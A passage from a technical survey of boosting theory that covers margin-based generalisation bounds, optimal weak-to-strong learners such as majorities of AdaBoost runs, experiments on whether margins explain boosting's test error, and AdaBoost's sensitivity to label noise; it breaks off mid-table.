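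Ignoring constants, Gao and Zhou's bound is tighter than this one only if τ is below 1/ln n, which is about 7% for a million examples.

### What a lower bound proves

If an upper bound is loose, either a better proof could tighten it or margins do not determine the error any more closely. To distinguish these cases, a lower bound uses a source of examples, a class of base classifiers and a vote that has large margins on the training data but a high generalisation error. Any theorem that uses only τ, θ, n and the size of the class also applies to this vote, so it cannot guarantee an error below this vote's. Votes on real data may still have a much lower error than the constructed one.

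In 2019, Grønlund and colleagues proved the first lower bounds of this kind. One of them applies to every learning algorithm. For any algorithm there is a source on which, with probability at least 1/100, some vote has a low-margin share of at most τ, but the vote that the algorithm returns has an error of at least

τ + c · (√(τA) + A).

For the last term, the construction puts nearly all the probability on a single point and gives each of the others a probability of 1/(10n). Each of these rare points is missing from the sample about 90% of the time. Since the labels are random, an algorithm can only guess the labels of the missing points and gets about half of them wrong. With K rare points, its error is about 0.045·K/n. K cannot be much larger than ln|H|/θ², because votes over the class would then no longer reach margin θ on the sample. When K is about that large, the error is of order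 A.

The square-root term comes from noisy labels. Each rare point appears with its preferred label only slightly more than half the time, so an algorithm cannot identify that label from too few examples of the point.

The other lower bound from 2019 concerns a single bad vote, which the proof picks after looking at the sample. Its error is at least

τ + c · (√(τA) + A ln n).

For small τ this matches Gao and Zhou's bound, so the logarithm in Breiman's bound is unavoidable in any theorem that covers every vote. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, raised the square-root term of the lower bound to √(τ A ln(1/τ)) and conjectured that the resulting bound is tight.

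### The exact answer for finite classes

Larsen and Schalburg confirmed the conjecture in November 2025 with a matching upper bound:

generalisation error ≤ τ + c · (√(τ A ln(e/τ)) + A ln(1/A)).

The last logarithm is ln(1/A) instead of ln n, and the 2020 proof, read closely, gives a lower bound of the same form. The two bounds match except possibly when n is exponentially large in some power of |H|, which the lower bound does not cover.

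Larsen and Schalburg keep two helpful terms that the 1998 proof discards. One is the share of training examples on which the small vote over N classifiers has a margin above θ/2 but the full vote has a margin of at most θ. They subtract this from the share of new examples on which the small vote has a margin above θ/2 but the full vote is wrong.

The small vote's chance of having a margin above θ/2 depends only on the full vote's margin. The proof can therefore use the same function of that margin for both shares, averaging it over new examples for one and over the training examples for the other. The two averages differ only by sampling error, which Rademacher complexity bounds by about exp(−θ²N/c)·√A. The corresponding bound in the 1998 proof lacks the factor √A. Because the new bound is smaller, N can be of order ln(e/τ)/θ² instead of ln n/θ².

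The improvement is modest. With a million examples and τ = 0.1, ln n is 13.8 and ln(e/τ) is 3.3, so the square-root term falls by about half if the constants are equal.

### Infinite classes

For a class of VC dimension d, the corresponding quantity is

B = d / (θ²n).

If every training margin is at least θ, Gao and Zhou's bound for such classes is of order B·ln(n/d)·ln n. Like the 1998 bound for such classes, it contains two logarithms. In February 2025, Høgsgaard and Larsen replaced the product of the two with

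Γ = ln(1/B) · (ln ln(1/B))²,

which gives, for every τ,

generalisation error ≤ τ + c · (√(τ B Γ) + B Γ).

Their proof draws a second sample of n examples and pools it with the first. It then approximates the infinitely many votes with a finite list of functions, so that every vote is within θ/2 of some listed function at all 2n examples. The logarithm of the list's length replaces ln M. To shorten the list, they clip every vote's values at −θ and θ, since the proof doesn't depend on how far a value lies beyond these limits. The factor (ln ln(1/B))² comes from the theorem that bounds the list's length.

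### AdaBoost's exact rate

Høgsgaard removed that factor in July 2026 for votes whose training margins are all above θ. The proof counts sets of examples instead of votes. Høgsgaard writes that the idea came up during work with the language model ChatGPT 5.5.

Let D be a constant times d/θ². A vote is bad if all its n training margins are above θ but its generalisation error is at least ε. The aim is to find an ε for which a bad vote exists with probability at most δ.

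The first step adds a second sample of m = εn/2 examples. A given bad vote errs on each of them with probability at least ε, so it is wrong on all of them with probability at least ε^m. Therefore

A vote is bad if it has margins above θ on the first n examples but is wrong on a new example with probability at least ε. If a bad vote exists, it is wrong on all m other independent examples with probability at least ε^m. Therefore P(a bad vote exists) ≤ P(some vote has margins above θ on the first n examples and is wrong on all m others) / ε^m.

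Standard proofs use a second sample as large as the first and require only that the vote makes many mistakes on it. This proof uses a smaller second sample, and the vote is wrong on every example in it.

The next step pools the N = n + m examples. They all come independently from the same source, so any m of them are equally likely to form the second sample. Call a set of m pooled examples admissible if some vote is wrong on all of them and has a margin above θ on all the others. The probability on the right-hand side is then the average number of admissible sets divided by C(N, m), the number of all sets of that size. C(N, m) is at least (N/m)^m, and m is at most εN/2, so ε^m · C(N, m) is at least 2^m. This gives

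P(a bad vote exists) ≤ (average number of admissible sets) / 2^m.

We still need to count the admissible sets. Suppose they can split some k of the pooled examples in every possible way. For each of the k examples, toss a fair coin to decide whether it should lie inside the admissible set, and let σ be −1 if it should and +1 if it should not. Whatever the tosses, some vote f has a margin y·f(x) above θ where σ = +1 and at most zero where σ = −1. The product σ·(y·f(x) − θ/2) is then at least θ/2 on each of the k examples, and so is its average over them.

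Over all the coin tosses, the term with the fixed number θ/2 averages to zero, which leaves the average product of σ·y and f(x). Since σ·y is also a fair coin toss, no vote can do better on this product than the best single base classifier, whose mean product is at most a constant times √(d/k). Hence θ/2 is at most a constant times √(d/k), so k is at most D.

The collection of admissible sets therefore has VC dimension at most D, so by Sauer's lemma it contains at most (eN/D)^D sets. The probability that a bad vote exists is then at most (eN/D)^D / 2^m, which is below δ once m is larger than a multiple of D ln(n/D) + ln(1/δ). Since m is εn/2, ε is of order (D ln(n/D) + ln(1/δ))/n.

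If the weak learner always has an edge of at least γ, AdaBoost's training margins are all above γ/2 after ln(n)/γ² rounds. Setting θ = γ/2 gives

generalisation error of AdaBoost ≤ c · (d ln(γ²n/d) / (γ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n).

### Why AdaBoost uses more examples than necessary

A better analysis of AdaBoost cannot remove the remaining logarithm. In *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner*, Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert (2023) construct a weak learner that meets its accuracy requirement in every round but still leads AdaBoost to an error of order d ln(γ²n/d)/(γ²n).

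In their example, the points are equally likely and all have the label +1, which AdaBoost does not know. There are about n/ln(γ²n/d) points, few enough for the sample to contain most of them, but it still misses about d/γ². For instance, 100,000 draws from 30,000 equally likely points miss about 1,070 of them, or 3.6%. This is close to d/γ² when d = 10 and γ = 0.1, which is 1,000.

AdaBoost gives every training example a positive weight in every round, so the weak learner can identify the points missing from the sample. It always returns a classifier that has an edge of at least γ on the weighted examples, as required, but is wrong on slightly more than half of the missing points. Such classifiers exist because the class includes up to 2^(d−1) random ones. For any weighting concentrated on about d/γ² points, that is enough for some of them to have an edge of γ on the weighted points and an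 edge of −γ on the missing ones.

When the weighting is spread over many points, the weak learner returns a classifier that predicts +1 everywhere except on a fixed set of order d/γ² points. If AdaBoost gives this classifier much voting weight, the vote is wrong on the fixed set, and if it gives little, the vote is wrong on many of the points missing from the training sample. Either way, the vote is wrong on order d/γ² points, each with probability about ln(γ²n/d)/n.

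The lower bound holds if d is at least of order ln(1/γ) and n lies between order d/γ² and a doubly exponential function of d. It extends to variants of AdaBoost that also run the weak learner on the full training set. It would not apply to a booster that ran the weak learner on only a random subset of the examples, because the weak learner could not distinguish points missing from the training set from points left out of the subset. Practical weak learners are not adversarial, so the result limits what AdaBoost can guarantee but does not predict its performance on ordinary data.

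### Votes over boosted votes

The best possible rate for any learner with access to a weak learner is

d/(γ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n,

apart from a constant factor. Larsen and Ritzert (2022), in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, proved that no algorithm can always do better, even one that knows the distribution of the points and the class of possible labellings. They also gave the first algorithm that reaches this rate.

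They start from a bound for a modest target. With order d/γ² + ln(1/δ) examples, and no extra logarithmic factor, every vote whose training margins are all at least γ has an error of at most 1/200. To get from 1/200 down to the best rate, they train many boosted votes on overlapping parts of the data and take a majority vote over their predictions. They choose the parts with a recursive scheme due to Hanneke, which splits the sample into quarters and keeps one for further splitting. Three branches each receive a different pair of the remaining quarters, so each branch lacks a quarter that the other two have.

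The recursive scheme takes about n^0.79 boosted votes, which is thousands for 100,000 examples. Simpler methods followed. In 2023 Larsen showed that bagging can replace the recursive scheme. Høgsgaard, Larsen and Mathiasen (2024), in *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning*, split the data into five equal parts, run AdaBoost on each and take a majority vote of the five resulting classifiers. Høgsgaard and Larsen reduced the number of parts to three in 2025.

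| Method | Runs of AdaBoost or a close variant | Examples per run | Error guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Ritzert, 2022 | about n^0.79 | about two thirds of n | with probability 1 − δ |
| Bagging, 2023 | of order ln(n/δ) | n draws with replacement | with probability 1 − δ |
| Majority of five, 2024 | 5 | n/5 | on average over samples |
| Majority of three, 2025 | 3 | n/3 | on average over samples |

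In these classifiers, each boosted vote outputs only the sign of its total, +1 or −1, and the final vote counts only these signs, so none of them is a single weighted vote over the base classifiers.

Høgsgaard and colleagues ran a pilot study on real data and on the data distribution from the 2023 lower bound. They found signs that the majority of five does best on large datasets and bagged AdaBoost on small ones.

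### Why a vote of three removes the logarithm

Suppose we use AdaBoost to train three votes on independent samples of n examples each. Let p be the probability that AdaBoost, trained on n random examples, misclassifies a fixed point x. Because the samples are independent, the three votes err independently on x, as Condorcet's theorem requires. Their majority is wrong on x with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is at most 3p².

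Now group the points by p. Group i contains the points for which p lies between 2^(−i−1) and 2^(−i), and Pᵢ is the probability that a new point belongs to it. About nPᵢ training examples fall into group i, and AdaBoost's margins on them are all above γ/2. The margin bound therefore also applies within the group, with nPᵢ examples in place of n. With xᵢ = γ²nPᵢ/d, it says that the error rate inside the group is at most of order ln(xᵢ)/xᵢ. By definition, this error rate is at least 2^(−i−1). Hence xᵢ is at most of order (i + 1)·2^i, and

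Pᵢ ≤ c · (i + 1) · 2^i · d/(γ²n).

Points on which AdaBoost seldom errs can thus be much more common than points on which it often errs. The table gives upper limits in units of d/(γ²n), omitting the constant c.

| AdaBoost errs with probability up to | Share of all points | Contribution to the error of one vote | Contribution to the error of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1/8 | 32 | 4 | 1.5 |
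| 1/64 | 448 | 7 | 0.33 |

For one boosted vote, the limits on the contributions do not shrink from group to group, so their sum grows with the number of groups and the error bound can include a logarithmic factor. For three votes, group i contributes at most 3(i + 1)/2^i. These limits add up to at most 12 over any number of groups, so the error of the majority is of order d/(γ²n). The majority cannot correct errors on points where AdaBoost is usually wrong, but those points make up a share of only about d/(γ²n).

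Høgsgaard and Larsen made this argument with their own slightly weaker rate, and the sum still converges despite the extra factor. It matters that their logarithm contains γ²n/d rather than n or n/d. With a logarithm of γn/d, for instance, the result would keep an unnecessary factor of ln(1/γ). The 2024 proof avoided the problem by using the cruder rate √(d/(γ²n)), which allows Pᵢ to grow like 4^i. The sum then converges only if an error requires three votes to be wrong at once, which takes a majority of five.

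### How the rates compare

For votes with training margins of order γ, the rates below leave out all constants and use d = 10 and γ = 0.1.

| Result | Rate | n = 100,000 | n = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Zhou, 2013 | d ln(n/d) ln n / (γ²n) | 1.06 | 0.022 |
| Rademacher complexity alone | √(d/(γ²n)) | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2025 | d Γ / (γ²n) | 0.11 | 0.0045 |
| Høgsgaard, 2026 (exact for AdaBoost) | d ln(γ²n/d) / (γ²n) | 0.046 | 0.0009 |
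| Best possible | d/(γ²n) | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

Bringing the rate down to 1% takes about 25 million examples under the 2013 formula, about 650,000 under the exact rate for AdaBoost, and 100,000 under the best possible rate. These figures treat the constants as 1, but the proved constants are larger, so the figures only show how the formulas grow and do not guarantee any particular error.

### Simple base classes need fewer examples

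The rate d/(γ²n) is the best possible when only the class's VC dimension is known. Koltchinskii and Panchenko had already found that the rate can be better for simple classes. For votes over classifiers of VC dimension 2, with no training errors and a smallest training margin of θ, their bound is of order (1/(θn))^(2/3), which depends less on the margin than 1/(θ²n) does. In experiments with AdaBoost, they found that a constant of 1 worked rather well in bounds of this type, although the constant from their proof is unknown.

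da Cunha and colleagues give a general answer in terms of the γ-VC dimension, the largest number of points on which votes with a margin of 2γ can produce every labelling. If every labelling of K points is possible, a learner has to see most of those points, and if they are rare this takes order K/ε examples for an error of ε. Bagged AdaBoost needs no more than this, apart from constants, one of which lowers the edge at which the dimension is measured. An earlier method had matched the lower limit more closely, but it requires full knowledge of the base class and can be impractical to run, whereas bagged AdaBoost only has to call the weak learner.

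For stumps on one feature with an edge of 0.01, d/γ² is 20,000, but the γ-VC dimension is 50. Ignoring constants, reaching 1% error then takes about 5,000 examples instead of two million.

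## Whether margins explain the low test error of boosting

The margin bounds hold for every vote, but they do not show that large margins are the reason boosted votes do well on new data. Adding a stump and its reverse, with equal weights, to any vote changes no predictions because the two cancel on every point, but it shrinks every margin because the total weight grows. If the pair takes half of the total weight, all the margins halve and the extra term in the 1998 bound doubles, while the test error stays the same.

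Schapire and colleagues made a stronger claim about boosting, that its test error is low because it produces large margins. If so, the test error should fall when the margins rise and the other two quantities in the bound, the number of examples and the complexity of the base classifiers, stay fixed. Breiman (1999) tested this in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, and the test error rose.

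### Breiman's arc-gv

Breiman's algorithm, arc-gv, is AdaBoost with a different voting weight for each new classifier. If ε_t is the classifier's weighted error and θ_t is the smallest margin that the vote so far has on any training example, the weight is

α_t = ½ ln((1 − ε_t)/ε_t) − ½ ln((1 + θ_t)/(1 − θ_t)).

AdaBoost chooses each classifier's weight to minimise that round's factor in the bound on the share of examples with margins up to 0. Arc-gv subtracts a second term from this weight to minimise the corresponding factor for margins up to θ_t, the smallest margin so far, so each round focuses on the examples with the lowest margins. For example, AdaBoost gives a classifier with a weighted error of 0.4 a weight of 0.20. Arc-gv gives it 0.10 if the smallest margin is 0.1, and zero if the smallest margin is 0.2, which is twice the classifier's edge. If every round uses the classifier with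 the largest edge, Arc-gv's smallest margin converges to the largest possible value, but AdaBoost's does not always do so.

Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, describe an experiment in which Breiman ran AdaBoost and arc-gv for 100 rounds with trees from CART, a standard decision-tree program. He pruned every tree to the same number of leaves to keep the complexity equal. With 16 leaves, the whole margin distribution was higher for arc-gv than for AdaBoost, but so was the test error in almost every case. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete".

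### Reyzin and Schapire's reply

Reyzin and Schapire repeated the experiment on five two-class datasets, each with ten random splits into training and test examples. They ran 500 rounds because arc-gv's margins were not clearly higher before then. In each cell below, the left number is for AdaBoost and the right one for arc-gv. Depth is the largest number of tests from the top of a tree to any leaf. The last column gives the test error of the individual trees minus their training error.

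| Data | Test error of the vote (%) | Smallest margin | Average depth of the trees | Gap for single trees (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 | 3.5 / 4.1 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 | 8.9 / 9.9 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 | 1.9 / 2.0 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 | 3.7 / 4.1 |
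| Splice (DNA sequences) | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 | 4.3 / 4.7 |

The largest difference in test error was on the ionosphere data, but it is also the least reliable, because each test set had only 36 examples and the gap is about one and a half mistakes per split. On the digits 1 and 7, with 5,000 test examples, arc-gv made about 40 more mistakes.

The experiment had therefore reproduced Breiman's result, but arc-gv's trees were deeper on all five datasets. A tree with 16 leaves can have any depth from 4, if perfectly balanced, to 15, if it is a single chain of tests. A deep leaf is reached through a long sequence of tests, so it tends to cover a few special cases and is more likely to overfit. The last column supports this, since the gap between test and training error was wider for arc-gv's trees on every dataset. Reyzin and Schapire concluded that Breiman had not held complexity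 fixed, and that his result is consistent with the margin theory.

The reply is weaker than it appears. Trees with 16 leaves have about 9.7 million possible shapes, and the logarithm of that number is about 16. In the digit images, each of the 196 pixels has four intensity levels and so three possible thresholds, which gives 588 tests. Choosing one of these tests for each of the 15 splits adds about 96 to the logarithm. A rule that allowed only the shallowest shape would therefore reduce the extra term in the 1998 bound by only about 7%. On the digits 1 and 7, the depths and the gaps were also nearly equal, yet arc-gv's test error was almost twice as high.

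The individual trees in arc-gv's votes were also more accurate on test data than AdaBoost's, even though arc-gv's combined vote was less accurate. On the digits 4 and 9, for example, arc-gv's trees had an average test error of 21.9%, against 24.8% for AdaBoost's.

Reyzin and Schapire then used decision stumps, which all have the same complexity by almost any measure, and ran both algorithms for 100 rounds on 100 splits.

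| Data | Test error of the vote (%) | Smallest margin | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.29 / 4.15 | −0.06 / −0.01 | 0.27 / 0.07 |
| Ionosphere | 9.58 / 10.27 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.20 / 0.09 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.10 / 1.12 | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.36 / 0.14 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.28 / 6.38 | −0.07 / −0.02 | 0.20 / 0.05 |
| Splice | 6.79 / 7.22 | −0.07 / −0.01 | 0.21 / 0.06 |

AdaBoost had a higher average margin than arc-gv on all five datasets and a lower test error on four. Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three. When arc-gv could not choose more complex trees, it raised the smallest margin by lowering other margins. The margin bound depends on how many examples have small margins, so the theory then no longer predicts that arc-gv should have the lower test error.

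But these figures also suggest that the average margin has little effect. On the digits 4 and 9, AdaBoost's average margin was four times as high as arc-gv's, and its test error was only 0.1 percentage points lower.

### The same voters with different weights

*Boosting in the Limit* (Grove and Schuurmans, 1998) held complexity fixed more cleanly, by keeping the base classifiers and changing only their weights. Its algorithm, LP-AdaBoost, runs AdaBoost and then uses linear programming to find the weights that maximize the smallest margin for the same classifiers. The new weights usually raised the test error. Grove and Schuurmans concluded that "no simple version of the minimum-margin story can be complete". Deeper trees cannot explain this result, because both votes contain the same trees.

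A similar experiment supports the margin theory. The DOOM algorithm also takes its base classifiers from AdaBoost, but it chooses weights that minimise a function of all the margins. According to *Boosting Algorithms as Gradient Descent*, it improved on AdaBoost. New weights can therefore help or hurt, depending on which feature of the margin distribution they improve.

### The smallest margin and the whole distribution

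Gao and Zhou also proved a bound based on the k-th smallest margin. For any fixed k, it shrinks as fast with the number of examples as the bound based on the smallest margin. On a large sample, theory therefore gives no reason to prefer the smallest margin to the second or third smallest.

The average margin is not enough by itself either. Gao and Zhou illustrate this with three votes that have the same average margin but error rates of 0, ⅓ and ½. For instance, the average is 0.2 when every point has a margin of 0.2, when two thirds of the points have a margin of 0.8 and the rest −1, or when half have a margin of 1 and the other half −0.6. The spread of the margins also matters, as it does in the C-bound, and Gao and Zhou proved a generalisation bound that uses both the average and the spread.

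Gao and Zhou call their results a complete answer to Breiman's doubt. Breiman had argued that the smallest margin must matter more than the distribution of margins, because his bound, based on the smallest margin, was sharper than the one based on the distribution. Gao and Zhou's bound uses the distribution and is sharper still, which removes that argument, though it too is only an upper bound on the test error.

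In *A Refined Margin Analysis for Boosting Algorithms via Equilibrium Margin*, Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011) tested the margin distribution directly. Their bound balances the share of training examples below a margin threshold against a penalty that grows as the threshold shrinks. The equilibrium margin is the threshold at which the bound is lowest. If one vote has a larger equilibrium margin than another and a smaller share of examples below that margin, its bound is lower, and the theory predicts a lower test error.

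The experiments compared AdaBoost with LP-AdaBoost on 17 datasets, first using stumps and then eight-leaf trees of a fixed shape. The table counts the datasets where the results agreed with the theory, including those where the two voting classifiers tied on every measure.

| Base classifiers | 12 datasets with over 1,000 examples | 5 datasets with at most 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 11 | 4 |
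| Trees with eight leaves | 8 | 1 |

With stumps on a two-class version of the letter data, LP-AdaBoost raised the smallest margin from −0.31 to 0 but left about 90% of the training examples with margins of practically zero. Its test error was 20.2%, against 19.0% for AdaBoost. On a dataset of image segments, LP-AdaBoost had both the better equilibrium margin and the lower test error. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2008), in *On the Margin Explanation of Boosting Algorithms*, had already found that AdaBoost usually has a larger equilibrium margin and a smaller test error than arc-gv.

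This is the best evidence that the distribution of margins matters more than the smallest margin, but the theorem guarantees very little here. The bound can never be lower than the share of examples below AdaBoost's equilibrium margin, and with stumps that share exceeded one half on 10 of the 12 larger datasets. The equilibrium margin ranked the votes well, though no guarantee explains why it should when the bound is that high. It ranked them poorly with trees on small datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loose bound and a crude measure of the trees' complexity.

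### Variance reduction

Before the margin theory, the main explanation was that voting averages out chance variation in training. The bias of a learning algorithm is the error that would remain after a vote over infinitely many independently trained classifiers, and its variance is the additional error from training only one. In *Arcing classifiers*, Breiman argued that boosting mainly reduces variance. If so, boosting should help unstable learners such as large decision trees, which change a lot when the training examples change, and do little for stable ones. Breiman found that boosting did not help linear discriminant analysis, a stable method.

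Schapire and colleagues tested this with stumps, which are fairly stable, on artificial data. They trained on 300 examples, repeated each run 1,000 times and estimated bias and variance from the results. On the ringnorm dataset, boosting cut the error of stumps from 40.6% to 12.2%. The bias fell from 46.9% to 4.1%, and the variance rose from −7.9% to 6.6%. With this definition, the variance is negative when one classifier errs less often than a vote over many. Bagging, which only averages, left the error at 41.4%. On the twonorm dataset, boosting cut the error from 33.3% to 5.3%, and nearly all of the reduction was in the variance, so boosting can reduce either bias or variance.

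Averaging over resamples may not remove variance, even when variance is almost all of the error. In another of their examples, each point has seven features, and each feature equals the label with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The learner picks the single feature that best predicts the training labels. A vote over all seven features errs on 0.3% of points, so about 9.7 points of the single feature's 10% error are variance. With 500 training examples, bagging still had an error of 5.6% after 200 rounds, because a few features fit that sample slightly better by chance and the learner chose them in most of the resamples. Boosting reached 0.6%, because its reweighting makes the learner choose other features.

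The two accounts may be less separate than they seem. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications* shows how to reduce margins to bias and variance. For a plain two-class vote, let v be the share of voters that disagree with the majority on a point. The margin is 1 − 2v if the majority is right and −(1 − 2v) if it is wrong, so v measures the variance at that point and the sign of the margin gives the bias. Both accounts then describe the same quantities but differ on how boosting changes them.

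### Boosting as fitting a loss

In 2000, the statisticians Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani described AdaBoost in a form more familiar to statisticians, as a way of fitting a sum of simple functions step by step. Each round adds one classifier, with the weight that most reduces the exponential loss, which is the average of exp(−y·F(x)) over the training examples, where F is the unnormalised vote. The standard proof uses this same average to bound the training error.

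This view predicts that we can calculate the probability p that a point has label +1 from the vote F. The point's expected loss is p·exp(−F) + (1 − p)·exp(F), which is smallest at F = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). The view also suggests the usual precautions against overfitting, such as using weak base classifiers and stopping early.

Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, collect evidence against this account:

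- In a simulation by Mease and Wyner, the exponential loss on test data rose with every round while the test error fell.
- A variant called Beta-Boost keeps the loss constant by design and did about as well as AdaBoost on simulated data.
- Freund and colleagues compared AdaBoost with two other algorithms that minimise the same loss, one quickly and one slowly, and AdaBoost had a clearly lower error than both.
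- The probabilities calculated from F often drift to 0 and 1, even when the predicted labels are good.

The loss describes correctly what AdaBoost does in each round, but many different votes reach a low loss, and their test errors differ.

### Averages of classifiers that fit the data exactly

Wyner and colleagues propose that AdaBoost and random forests both work because they average classifiers that fit their training data exactly. If such a classifier fits each unusual example only in a tiny region around it, the example has little effect on the classifier's predictions elsewhere. These regions differ from one classifier to the next, so averaging shrinks them further.

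A random forest is such an average because each fully grown tree fits its own resample. For AdaBoost, Wyner and colleagues split the vote into blocks of consecutive rounds. The first block is AdaBoost stopped early. Each later block is AdaBoost started from unequal example weights, and it can still reach zero training error. A run of 1,000 rounds can therefore be a vote over ten 100-round blocks that each fit the data perfectly.

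In one simulation with 400 examples and partly random labels, AdaBoost fitted the training data after ten rounds. Averaged over 200 repetitions, its vote disagreed with the best possible rule on 19% of new points after ten rounds and on 15% after 100. Errors were also less correlated between AdaBoost's blocks of trees, at 0.49 on average, than between those of a random forest (0.81) or bagging (0.92). By the earlier formula for correlated voters, ten blocks count for 1.9 independent ones with AdaBoost and 1.1 with bagging. But AdaBoost's blocks had ten trees each and the bagged ones had 100, and large blocks of randomly resampled trees resemble each other because they are large.

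Wyner and colleagues' account is incomplete because they give no exact definition of fitting locally and do not know under what conditions AdaBoost makes its blocks differ. Boosting can also work without fitting the training data exactly. In Reyzin and Schapire's runs with stumps on the digits 4 and 9, the smallest margin was negative, so the vote made training errors. Its test error was 6.3%, compared with an average of 42.4% for its individual stumps.

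### Where the predictions differ

| Account | Which base classifiers work best | More rounds after the training error reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | Those with the best balance of large margins and low complexity | Help if they improve the margins |
| Variance reduction | Unstable ones, such as deep trees | Help if they average out more accidents |
| Fitting a loss | Weak ones, such as stumps or shallow trees | Can cause overfitting |
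| Averaging exact fits | Deep trees | Help by adding more exact fits to the average |

Two results from Wyner and colleagues contradict the advice to keep the base classifiers weak. The first comes from 5,404 spoken vowels, described by five sound measurements each, where the task is to tell nasal vowels from oral ones. They boosted trees of different depths for 1,000 rounds, and the test error fell steadily as the trees got deeper. It was 9.0% at depth 8, against 9.4% for a random forest. The second comes from the simulation with partly random labels. After 250 rounds, boosted stumps disagreed with the best rule on 14.1% of new points and boosted deep trees on 11.6%, although a sum of stumps can represent the best rule in that problem. The stumps began to overfit after about 25 rounds.

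Results from boosting deep trees do not show whether margins or exact fits explain the low test error, because boosting deep trees usually produces larger margins as well. A decisive experiment would compare two boosting algorithms with equally complex base classifiers, where one algorithm has higher margins across the whole distribution. Reyzin and Schapire looked for a base class that would give arc-gv higher margins than AdaBoost under these conditions. In every case they tried with complexity held constant, AdaBoost had the higher average margin, and they suspected that arc-gv may be unable to raise its margins overall without using more complex classifiers.

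## Noisy labels and more than two classes

Boosting keeps reweighting the training examples until the vote matches every label, including any that are wrong.

### What one wrong label does

Suppose a training set contains the same point twice, once with the correct label and once with the wrong one. If each copy has half the weight, every classifier is right on exactly half the weight, because it predicts the same label for both copies. The weak-learning condition, which requires an edge of at least γ under every weighting, therefore fails for every positive γ, however rich the class of classifiers is.

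If all the points are distinct, wrong labels can shrink the edge without removing it. For example, if one stump perfectly labels 1,000 points on a line, its edge is ½. Flipping a random 10% of the labels cuts the line into about 180 pieces with alternating labels. If each end piece has half the weight of each other piece, no stump has an edge above about 0.003. A vote over stumps can still fit every label, but AdaBoost is guaranteed to do so only after about 450,000 rounds, and that vote is wrong around the flipped points.

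After each round of AdaBoost, the examples that the latest classifier got wrong have exactly half of the total weight. So if the first classifier is the true rule and 20% of the labels are wrong, the mislabeled examples have half of the weight in the second round, and each weighs four times as much as a correctly labeled one. The second classifier can beat chance only by agreeing with some of the wrong labels.

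Every classifier is right on one copy of the point that occurs twice with opposite labels and wrong on the other. The factors exp(α_t) and exp(−α_t) therefore cancel in the product of the two copies' weights, which grows by a factor of 1/Z_t² in each round. This product starts at 1/n² and can never exceed ¼, so Z₁Z₂…Z_T, the bound on the training error, never falls below 2/n. The sum of the squared edges over the whole run is therefore at most ½ ln(n/2). With 1,000 examples the limit is 3.1, so at most 310 rounds can have an edge of 0.1 or more.

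### Experiments with flipped labels

The classic experiment is in Dietterich's *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (1999). He replaced a random share of the labels in nine datasets with wrong ones and compared a single C4.5 tree, bagging with 200 trees and AdaBoost with up to 100. Each cell below gives the number of datasets on which the first method was significantly better, significantly worse, or not significantly different.

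| Labels changed | AdaBoost against one tree | Bagging against one tree | Bagging against AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 / 0 / 3 | 4 / 0 / 5 | 0 / 5 / 4 |
| 5% | 3 / 3 / 3 | 6 / 0 / 3 | 5 / 1 / 3 |
| 10% | 2 / 3 / 4 | 5 / 0 / 4 | 6 / 1 / 2 |
| 20% | 3 / 6 / 0 | 7 / 0 / 2 | 6 / 0 / 3 |

With noisy labels, AdaBoost went from the best method to the worst. On one dataset with 20% of the labels wrong, the mislabeled examples' share of AdaBoost's weight quickly approached half, and many of its trees did little better than guessing. Dietterich suggested that bagging succeeded because each resample omits some of the mislabeled examples, so the trees learn different mistakes, but he did not test this.

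Newer experiments show a smaller loss. Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, flipped 10% of the labels at random in eight two-class datasets. The table gives the average error across the eight datasets, in percent.

| Method | Clean labels | 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 18.3 | 22.3 |
| LogitBoost, which penalises large mistakes less | 18.7 | 21.9 |
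| XGBoost, a popular program for boosting trees, with a quadratic loss | 21.4 | 23.3 |
| RMBoost, their own method | 17.9 | 19.7 |

RMBoost maximises the average margin but keeps the vote's total on every example between −½ and ½, which limits how much any single example can affect the weights. On any one dataset, the differences are often within the standard deviation, which was mostly between 2 and 5 points.

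The evidence is mixed on how well the boosted trees in common use today tolerate label noise. *ITBoost* (2026) argues that all of them are susceptible, because each round concentrates on the examples with the largest errors. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) found them fairly robust to random label flips if training stops early. In one test with 30% noise, training on the noisy labels gave 76.9% accuracy, while detecting suspicious labels and correcting or removing them gave 72.6% to 74.6%.

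### Long and Servedio's four examples

AdaBoost's loss, exp(−y·F(x)), grows very fast for badly misclassified examples. A gentler loss, such as LogitBoost's, is only a partial remedy. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved this limitation for every smooth convex function of y·F(x) that never increases, is falling at zero, and tends to zero as y·F(x) grows. For every such loss and every noise rate between 0 and ½, there is a set of four examples that boosting learns perfectly from clean labels but gets half wrong when labels are randomly flipped at that rate.

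The construction uses two voters, h₁ and h₂, which output a number between −1 and 1 instead of just +1 or −1. All four examples have the true label +1.

| Example | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
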